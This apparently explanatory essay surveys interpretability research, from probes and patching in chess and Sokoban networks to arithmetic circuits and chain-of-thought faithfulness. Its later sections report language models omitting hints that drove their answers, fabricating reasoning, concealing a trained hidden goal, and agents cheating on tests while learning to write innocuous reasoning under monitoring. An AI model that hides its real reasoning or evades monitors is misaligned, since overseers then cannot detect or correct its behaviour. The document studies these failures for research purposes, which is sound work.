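AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so nobody taught it concepts such as king safety or mobility (how freely the pieces can move). McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether its network represents them anyway. They used *probes*, small models trained to read a chosen concept from a network's internal activity. If $z$ is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe computes

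$$\hat c = w \cdot z + b,$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $\hat c$ is as close as possible to the concept's true value. Each layer of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the weights made the probe rely on only some of them. The true values came from formulas in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and from 116 further definitions that covered such things as forks, pins and pawn structure. For concepts with a numerical score, the researchers trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others.

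They also trained probes to predict concepts from the raw board, and to predict random numbers instead of concepts. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the board. Many also appeared at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results.

The comparison with the raw board is important because the inner layers cannot contain any information that the board lacks. A sufficiently complicated probe could work out every one of these concepts from the board alone, whereas a simple probe measures how accessible the network has made a concept.

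A probe can detect a concept that has no effect on the network's moves. Suppose one unit counts the pawns, but every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe could read the number of pawns perfectly, yet removing the unit would not change any move. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the concept. For example, a probe for mobility could be responding to the presence of a queen, which usually has many moves.

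McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The same limit applies to their attempt to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts. Early in training, the count of pieces was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. These results give a plausible history of AlphaZero's style, but they do not show what share of its moves these concepts cause. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues later searched the network for concepts that are absent from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

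### Changing what Leela computes

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing whether the output changes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues removed the search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass, and tested whether it considers later moves during that pass.

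In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black can capture it only with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A person who plays the sacrifice because it leads to this checkmate already has h4 in mind. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so if it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move.

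The researchers tested this with patching, in four steps:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability it gave to the correct move.
2. They altered the board slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move, and recorded its activations.
3. They ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
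4. They measured how far the correct move's log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, had fallen.

The researchers chose alterations that had little effect on a smaller, weaker version of Leela, because an alteration that simple rules of thumb could pick up would probably affect both networks.

In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. In each puzzle, 61 squares had no special role. Patching the most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

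They also found part of the route the information takes. Leela's network contains *attention heads*, components that move information from one square to another. A single number in one of these heads controls how much information passes from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, even though it is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. A probe could also identify the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

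This is much better evidence than probing alone, but it comes from a highly selected set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that the weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, and kept about 22,500, or 2.5 percent. The effects were weaker in puzzles where Black's reply did not land on the same square as White's first move. The network evidently looks ahead in some difficult positions, but the experiment does not show how often it does so in an ordinary game.

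Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, confirmed that the network's look-ahead depends heavily on the position. He also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many puzzles in which Leela's look-ahead works but the network still plays the wrong move. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In some puzzles, a middle layer already prefers the winning move, but later layers replace it. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten"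 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

The look-ahead appeared to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network still favored the right move just before its last processing step.

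About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. To test this, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network do more to reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in the opposite direction, a technique called *steering*. Steering in layer 13 recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

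On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent. At the strength that worked best, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed but failed 129 it had previously solved.

Chess puzzles usually reward attacks and sacrifices, so more aggressive play might help even if the network had never found the solution. Among the general puzzles, the same steering solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before and 62.4 percent of the forgotten ones. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles gives reasonable support to the idea that caution overrides a solution.

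Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether Leela's training would have favoured the safe move on the forgotten puzzles. The network is trained to imitate the results of a search, and on these puzzles the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1 percent of its weight. The preference for safety therefore seems to be a generally sensible tendency that the network also applies to rare positions where the safe move is wrong.

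Leela does look ahead, but knowing this is not enough to predict its moves. One would also need to know when the network favors cautious moves, and Sandmann and colleagues have no precise account of how it produces that preference.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of what its moves would do.

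The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Drawn as arrows on the grid, the answers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The arrows predicted the player's later moves better if the researchers first made the player wait for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

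Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the player would normally take the short one. A linear probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and added the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the player solved the level by the long route.

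| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Same, with random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes of similar size also worked quite often, so the success rates mean little without that comparison. The researchers also used artificial levels, drawing 25 designs of each type and rotating or reflecting them to make 200. The results show that the plan influences the player's moves, but not how much of its ordinary play the plan explains.

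Looking inside the network can also explain behaviour that seems pointless from outside. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. This gives it more time to compute, and training rewards this behaviour. They also found that the network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead.

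Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how such a network builds its plan. Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square of the level. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a certain direction. The network fills in these channels roughly as follows:

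1. It marks possible first steps next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. It extends these marks into paths, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. It puts negative numbers at walls and other obstacles. These spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so another path can take its place.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

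A person can follow this account and recognise it as planning. To test it, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

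The account also helped the researchers change the network. It had trained only on levels of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. They also noticed that the path channels contain no measure of a path's length. The network tends to choose the shorter of two routes because the shorter one usually connects a box to its target first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer one.

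Earlier probes gave a less accurate picture of the same kind of network because, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, they gave weight to channels that only happened to vary with the plan. When the researchers used a probe's weights to redirect the player's movement, they succeeded in 20.7 percent of cases, compared with 53.2 percent when they changed the path channels directly. The difference was much smaller for box movements, at 82.5 percent with the probe and 86.3 percent with the path channels.

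The account is still incomplete, since the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. These percentages show how badly the network plays without certain parts, or how often someone can redirect it. They do not measure fidelity, which would require writing the four steps as a separate program and counting how often it chose the same move as the network.

### Two ways of adding numbers

For some very small networks, researchers have recovered an algorithm in full detail. One example is a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, like a clock with 113 hours. Nanda and colleagues described its method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network treats each number as an angle. If $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, it can combine the two angles using a school formula:

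$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b).$$

It combines the sines in a similar way and then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right).$$

Every term in the sum equals 1 when $c$ is correct. With $k=1$ alone, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, almost as high. Using several values of $k$ separates the right answer from its neighbors, because a wrong answer that scores well on one term usually scores badly on another. Anyone who knows trigonometry can see why the method gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs of numbers.

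In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the method that four general-purpose language models use for ordinary arithmetic. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers that the model reads and writes as a single *token*, the unit of text it processes.

The researchers first used patching to find which parts of the network affect the answer. They then replaced the activations of all the other parts with their averages over many arithmetic prompts. The remaining circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the network with every part averaged and 1 is the full model. This score measures how strongly the circuit favours the correct answer on sums that the model gets right. It is not the share of the model's answers that the circuit reproduces, and it does not explain the model's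 mistakes.

Within this circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to compute the answers. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call such patterns heuristics.

Several heuristics can together identify an answer. Suppose one favours numbers from 150 to 180, a second favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer to the example, satisfies all three. None of the heuristics carries out the subtraction, and their order does not matter.

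The researchers matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. A match required more than 60 percent overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron and those that fitted the heuristic. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" that develops throughout training, rather than following a general algorithm or memorising every sum. This would be true even if a model, when asked, described the method that children learn at school.

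### Is a list of heuristics a strategy?

A list like this explains some of the network's strategy. For a single sum, a person could look up which neurons were active and which answers each one favoured. The general idea, that many weak hints add up to one answer, is also easy to understand. A table such as Thompson's offers no such explanation, because its entries do not fall into types.

But the list does not give a person a usable method. To predict when the model will make a mistake, a reader would have to know how strongly each of some 3,200 neurons responds and add up their effects on hundreds of possible answers. Reading the list at ten seconds per neuron would take almost nine hours for subtraction alone. The list has no goals or stages that would let the reader skip most of it.

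The model's behaviour may have a very short description even though its mechanism does not. As long as the model subtracts correctly, "take the second number from the first" predicts every answer. This rule would be a perfect surrogate on the problems that Nikankin and colleagues used to find their circuit, because they chose only problems that the model got right. It would fail on the problems the model gets wrong, which are the ones an engineer most needs explained.

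The length of the list also depends on the terms used to describe the heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues chose their types of heuristic by looking at patterns of neuron activity, and a different set of terms might replace many entries with one. They cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that language models given extra training on addition represent numbers partly as waves, similar to the angles in the small network. Nikankin and colleagues consider this only one part of a more complex mechanism. If they are right, describing numbers as waves will shorten the list somewhat but will not reduce it to an algorithm.

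These models seem to have a describable way of doing arithmetic, but not a strategy in the sense of a plan with reasons. That conclusion is provisional, because there may be an algorithm that nobody has found. A network can also combine planning with general habits. Leela looks ahead in some positions, but habits such as caution can override the result.

### Features and traced circuits in language models

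Another problem is that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe this in *Unboxing the Black Box* as a major obstacle to the approach. They define a *feature* as an interpretable property that corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, not necessarily to a single neuron.

A network can store more features than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. Two neurons, for example, can hold three features if each is an arrow in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

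$$(1,\,0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If only one feature is present, the direction of the activations shows which one it is. But the first neuron responds to all three features, so studying it alone would reveal a confusing mixture. If all three features are present, they cancel out and both activations are zero. The arrangement works only because most features are absent most of the time.

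A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the separate features. It represents a list of activations $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$ that is zero or positive. Training typically minimises

$$\left\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first part penalises errors in reconstructing $x$, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. There are usually far more directions than neurons. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

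To trace a circuit, researchers can replace some of the network's layers with *transcoders*, which predict a layer's output using sparse features. This produces a diagram of how features influence one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One feature responds to the name and another to sport, and together they activate a feature for talk about basketball.

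A traced circuit is easier to read than a list of neurons, but the transcoders are surrogates for the original layers, and the diagram is accurate only if they closely match those layers. Tracing also often starts from a single prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, rely on effects measured on particular prompts and hold only for those prompts, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every input.

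The features may not be stable either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Some features never become active, and others are duplicates. A feature can split into several narrower ones or absorb part of another. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also change the features, so an auditor relying on a "deception" feature would want to know whether a second autoencoder had one too.

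Most of these methods explain one token at a time, but many important behaviours involve thousands of tokens. Each sum in Nikankin and colleagues' experiment had a one-token answer, so the network produced it in a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. Sandmann and colleagues compare such a model to a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought. Even a perfect circuit for one token would then explain only one step of many.

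### Training networks that are easier to read

Developers can also try to make circuits readable from the start through *weight-sparse training*, which forces most of a network's weights to zero so that each neuron receives input from only a few others. If 1,000 neurons feed into another 1,000, an ordinary layer has a million weights. With ten inputs per neuron, it has only 10,000 nonzero weights, and a person can examine all the inputs to a given neuron. Tracing that neuron back through three layers is still difficult because it could involve 1,000 paths.

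The method does not explain existing networks, because a sparse network trained for the same task may solve it differently. Developers would have to deploy the sparse network itself and may have to accept weaker performance. Sparse networks would at least suit automated checking, since the solver that Selvey and colleagues used for planning policies could handle them but not ordinary networks.

### How complete an explanation needs to be

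Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Barez and colleagues distinguish several research orientations, including an *ambitious* one that seeks a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms and a *pragmatic* one that looks for methods that improve safety and judges them by their performance on test tasks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka regard reverse engineering as the field's main goal but say most current research deals only with fragments of it, such as locating a feature or finding one circuit.

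Gauderis and colleagues defend something close to the ambitious position. They want explanations to be as complete as possible, though they accept that they are partial in practice. Their main reason is that if researchers divide a network into the wrong parts, they might describe each part correctly and still not explain the whole. Leela illustrates a related danger, because someone who had found only its look-ahead would have expected it to solve the forgotten puzzles.

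The ambitious programme would be much more practical if similar networks developed similar circuits, because researchers could then reuse what they had learned. Sawant and Krejčí think that without such similarity, efforts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure". Taufeeque and colleagues did find the same path-building weights in four other Sokoban networks, and AlphaZero's concepts developed in much the same way in two training runs. But in each case the networks shared a design and a task, so the results are weak evidence about whether two companies' language models have circuits in common.

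Supporters of the pragmatic approach can point out that partial knowledge has already been useful. Sandmann and colleagues improved Leela's puzzle solving without knowing exactly how the network implements caution, and the Sokoban network solved a much larger level while 21 of its channels remained unexplained. Complete explanations of large models may also be unattainable, because finding small circuits is computationally hard and the explanations could be too long to read.

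This approach is weak because a practical test covers only the cases it includes. Steering made Leela worse on 129 puzzles, and the researchers knew this only because they had tested those puzzles too. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. They also write that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the most serious failures, which tests of behaviour tend to miss.

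How complete an explanation must be depends largely on the claim it supports. A fair test on new positions is enough to show that a certain change makes a network play better. It is harder to show that a network has no hidden plan of a certain kind, because the plan could be in any part that nobody has explained. For the Sokoban network, this would mean ruling out such a plan in the 21 unlabelled channels, and the unexplained part of a large language model is far bigger.

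## Experiments that compare what AI systems say about their reasoning with what they do

Thompson's chess program contained no reasons for its moves, and researchers could read the Sokoban network's plans only with probes and interventions. Language models seem to make such work unnecessary, because anyone can ask them to explain their choices. If a player asks why a model recommends separating the king and rook, it will write a fluent paragraph about goals and threats. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer.

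Researchers already rely on the reasoning that models write out. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and classified them with the language model GPT-4o. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

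### Reasoning before the answer and accounts given afterwards

A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes as its reasoning before it answers. Each token becomes part of the model's input, so this text can affect the answer. If a user asks "how did you work that out?" afterwards, the model's explanation cannot have affected the answer and is at best an accurate reconstruction of how the model reached it.

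*Faithfulness* is whether a stated explanation reports what actually produced the decision. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the reasoning and not on some other factor that the reasoning merely justifies.
- The text discloses every critical cause, though it need not report every internal calculation.
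- The reasoning is sound by the standards of its subject.

The soundness condition is odd because an accurate report of a model's bad logic would fail it. Barez and colleagues say the condition is not a strict requirement.

In one example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 16, but then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and reaches the correct total of 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the model must have found the correct length by some computation that the text leaves out.

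When models explain their answers afterwards, they can leave out even what appeared in their chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting sentences into models' reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein. The answers changed accordingly, but the models rarely disclosed the influence afterwards. With extreme instructions, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1.0 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1 percent and Qwen3-235B in 17.9 percent. With more plausible instructions, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 35.3 percent. Models might report their own reasoning more often, since they had not produced the inserted sentences.

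### Planting a hint

The standard test of a chain of thought uses a cause that the researchers know about because they put it there:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and take the hint to be the cause.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

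The faithfulness rate is how often the reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer. If a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25 percent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, they arranged the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations never included the pattern and instead gave other reasons for the chosen answer.

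Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

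Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights and 498 multiple-choice questions. The rates at which the models' reasoning acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were almost unrelated to model size. They depended on the kind of hint and on how Young judged acknowledgment.

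| Hint | Acknowledged, according to one language model | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
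| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate under the single judge, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. It has the highest rate under the keyword search, which accepted any mention of what the professor said or believed.

The measured rate at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints depends heavily on the method. It was 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' test and 59 percent in one by Chua and Evans. Young found 74.8 percent with the single judge and 94.8 percent with the keyword search and panel, and attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Cornish and Rogers found that the model reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

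An answer can also switch by chance. With the hint about an earlier conversation, the answer switched in 650 of 5,976 trials. If any small change to the prompt would have moved 3 percent of the answers to the hinted option, the hint did not cause about 179 of those switches, and the model had no influence to acknowledge in them. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by suggesting a wrong answer to open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. A model is unlikely to arrive at that particular answer by guessing.

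These rates describe the reasoning, which a user may never read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 switched answers. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8 percent neither mentioned it. Young interprets this gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning, so brevity could explain much of the gap.

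### When the reasoning omits the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish an incomplete account from a false one. Any readable text has to leave out most of what a network does, because the network does many things at once.

They took chains of thought that had failed the test and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 percent. The text had therefore helped produce those answers even though it did not mention the hint. A hint can affect the answer through the text without being mentioned there, for instance by leading the model to write arguments for option C, which then lead it to choose C.

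They also drew many samples for each question to see whether at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 samples about 90 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that a single sample often omits the hint only because the sample is incomplete. But for hints in data tags or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

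The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that a user would see the hint mentioned, because a user normally reads one sample. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its samples would have about an 89 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of the text false, but the omission can still matter, depending on the reader's purpose. Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and its written reasoning discusses only income and debts. Those stated reasons may well have contributed to the refusal, but an auditor reading them to look for discrimination by postcode would miss it.

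### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers compared a model's account of its reasoning with the computation behind its answer. One example was the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer without writing any steps. By tracing circuits, the researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit exactly. If the first path puts the sum in the nineties and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

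When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic within a single pass. If so, its explanation need not match its calculation.

This is good evidence that a model can give a fluent but wrong account of how it reached a correct answer. It is less relevant to chains of thought, because Claude gave its account after answering. The question is also ambiguous, since someone who asks how you got 95 may want to know why 95 is right, and carrying the 1 explains that.

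The researchers' description of the computation is provisional too. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three other language models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add them somewhat like angles on a clock. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". These descriptions may overlap, but none of them matches the addition method taught in school.

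The Anthropic researchers also applied their method to written reasoning. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, its reasoning included the square root of 64, and features for that step were active inside the network. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, its reasoning described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint that the final answer was 4, it worked backwards to the intermediate value it needed, 0.8, and wrote that down as if it had calculated it. A reader could not have told from the text alone which reasoning was genuine.

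### When a model has to write things down

There is a good argument for trusting a chain of thought when the calculation is too long for a single pass through the network. A network with 40 layers can carry out only about 40 steps that each depend on the one before while it produces a single token. For a calculation that needs 200 such steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back in later passes, so the text must carry some of the information. Barez and colleagues accept that the text is part of the computation in this case. The argument also covers harmful behaviour that takes too much planning to do in a single pass.

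However, the model must be capable of the task. Claude could not easily calculate that cosine even with room to write, and it invented a result. Information can also pass through the text without being readable. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which adding meaningless filler, such as dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. The dots hold no intermediate results, but they give the network extra computation. A model may therefore do better after writing a long text even if it did not use what the text says.

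Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how strongly a model's written reasoning steps constrain its answer. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted the steps after that one, and had the model continue. With Gemma 2, a small model from Google, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy without the inserted errors was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent on these three sets.

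The difficulty of the task evidently mattered much more than the type of error. The type of error might also have explained the difference, because the school problems had mostly received changed numbers and the others misleading statements. But when Jia and Mu put changed numbers into hard arithmetic problems, 64.5 percent led to wrong answers, compared with 6.5 percent of misleading statements in school mathematics.

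This supports the argument only in part. Within general knowledge, one of the highest rates, 53.7 percent, was for the subject "global facts". Recalling a fact does not take a long calculation, so the model probably followed the planted error because it was unsure of the answer. The experiment measures how much the text influences the model, whether or not the model needed to write anything down. It also used only models with seven to nine billion weights, and the one trained specifically for reasoning followed fewer of the errors.

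Jia and Mu argue that written reasoning is difficult to monitor because the text has little to do with the answer on easy tasks, and errors on hard tasks spread before a monitor can react. They seem to overstate the problem with hard tasks, because a monitor that reads the reasoning before the system acts can still stop the action.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

*Monitorability* is how well someone can detect important behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. It requires less than faithfulness, because a monitor can detect an attempt to cheat on a test from some sign of it in the text, even if the text leaves out most of the computation. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that AI agents' chains of thought revealed such cheating. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating.

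Korbak and colleagues, who included several OpenAI researchers, argued in the same year that developers should protect this property and consider how their design decisions affect it. They called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, as Gizmodo recalled in September 2026. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to keep using chains of thought for monitoring, but they say that researchers who present one as an explanation should test whether it is faithful and publish the results.

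OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, and says developers also need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

Astra's design raised a related worry. It uses a *looped* Transformer, a network that sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With 40 layers and five loops, the 200-step calculation would fit into a single pass, and the model would no longer have to write anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies following OpenAI and going further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

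The case for written reasoning therefore depends on how a model is designed. A company could remove much of the need for it in its next model, and evidence about the old model's chains of thought would not apply to the new one.

### Training models to describe themselves

Developers can also train models to give more accurate accounts of their reasoning. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a method that changes the factors named as decisive in a chain of thought. If the bank's model attributes a refusal to high debts, researchers can check whether the decision changes when they lower the debts and stays the same when they change the postcode. Training can then reward the model when its behaviour matches its stated reasons.

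This would catch the missing postcode, but it checks only behaviour. Claude's account of its addition would be hard to refute this way, because the school method and the parallel paths give the same answers. They can even give the same wrong answer, 85, if a person forgets to carry the 1 or a network's rough estimate is ten too low.

Other researchers try to get descriptions from the activations themselves. In LatentQA, for example, they train a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Barez and colleagues discuss LatentQA in their survey of interpretability, where they treat self-interpreting models as a separate line of research. In their paper on chains of thought, they describe efficient methods of this kind as coarse or merely correlational. The descriptions these methods produce are verbal surrogates for the model's computation, and they may sound right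 for the same reason that Claude's account of carrying the 1 did.

Researchers can test a model's description of its reasoning by changing the network and checking whether the description changes too. When Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it normally answers Austin. Anthropic's researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, and it answered Sacramento. A model that could report its internal states should then say it had used California. Even that would be weak evidence, because anyone who saw the answer "Sacramento" could guess California.

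A convincing test has to rule out such guesses. *Privileged access* is the ability to know more about one's own workings than an outside observer could infer. Researchers can test for it by giving a second model the same questions and answers and asking it to explain the first model's behaviour. If the second model explains that behaviour as well as the first does, the first model's reports provide no evidence of privileged access.

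Researchers can also study a model whose hidden goal they already know. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of pleasing the automated systems that score models during training, including where those systems were biased. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for it inside the network. They knew what to look for, unlike an auditor examining an unfamiliar model.

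Training for faithfulness has had limited success so far. Tanneru and colleagues tried several ways of steering models towards faithful reasoning, but Barez and colleagues report that the models often went back to plausible but inaccurate explanations on complex problems. Zaman and Srivastava add that training on the hint test may produce models that mention hints more often but are no more faithful about anything else. Developers who train on one test of self-reports therefore need a different test to judge the result.

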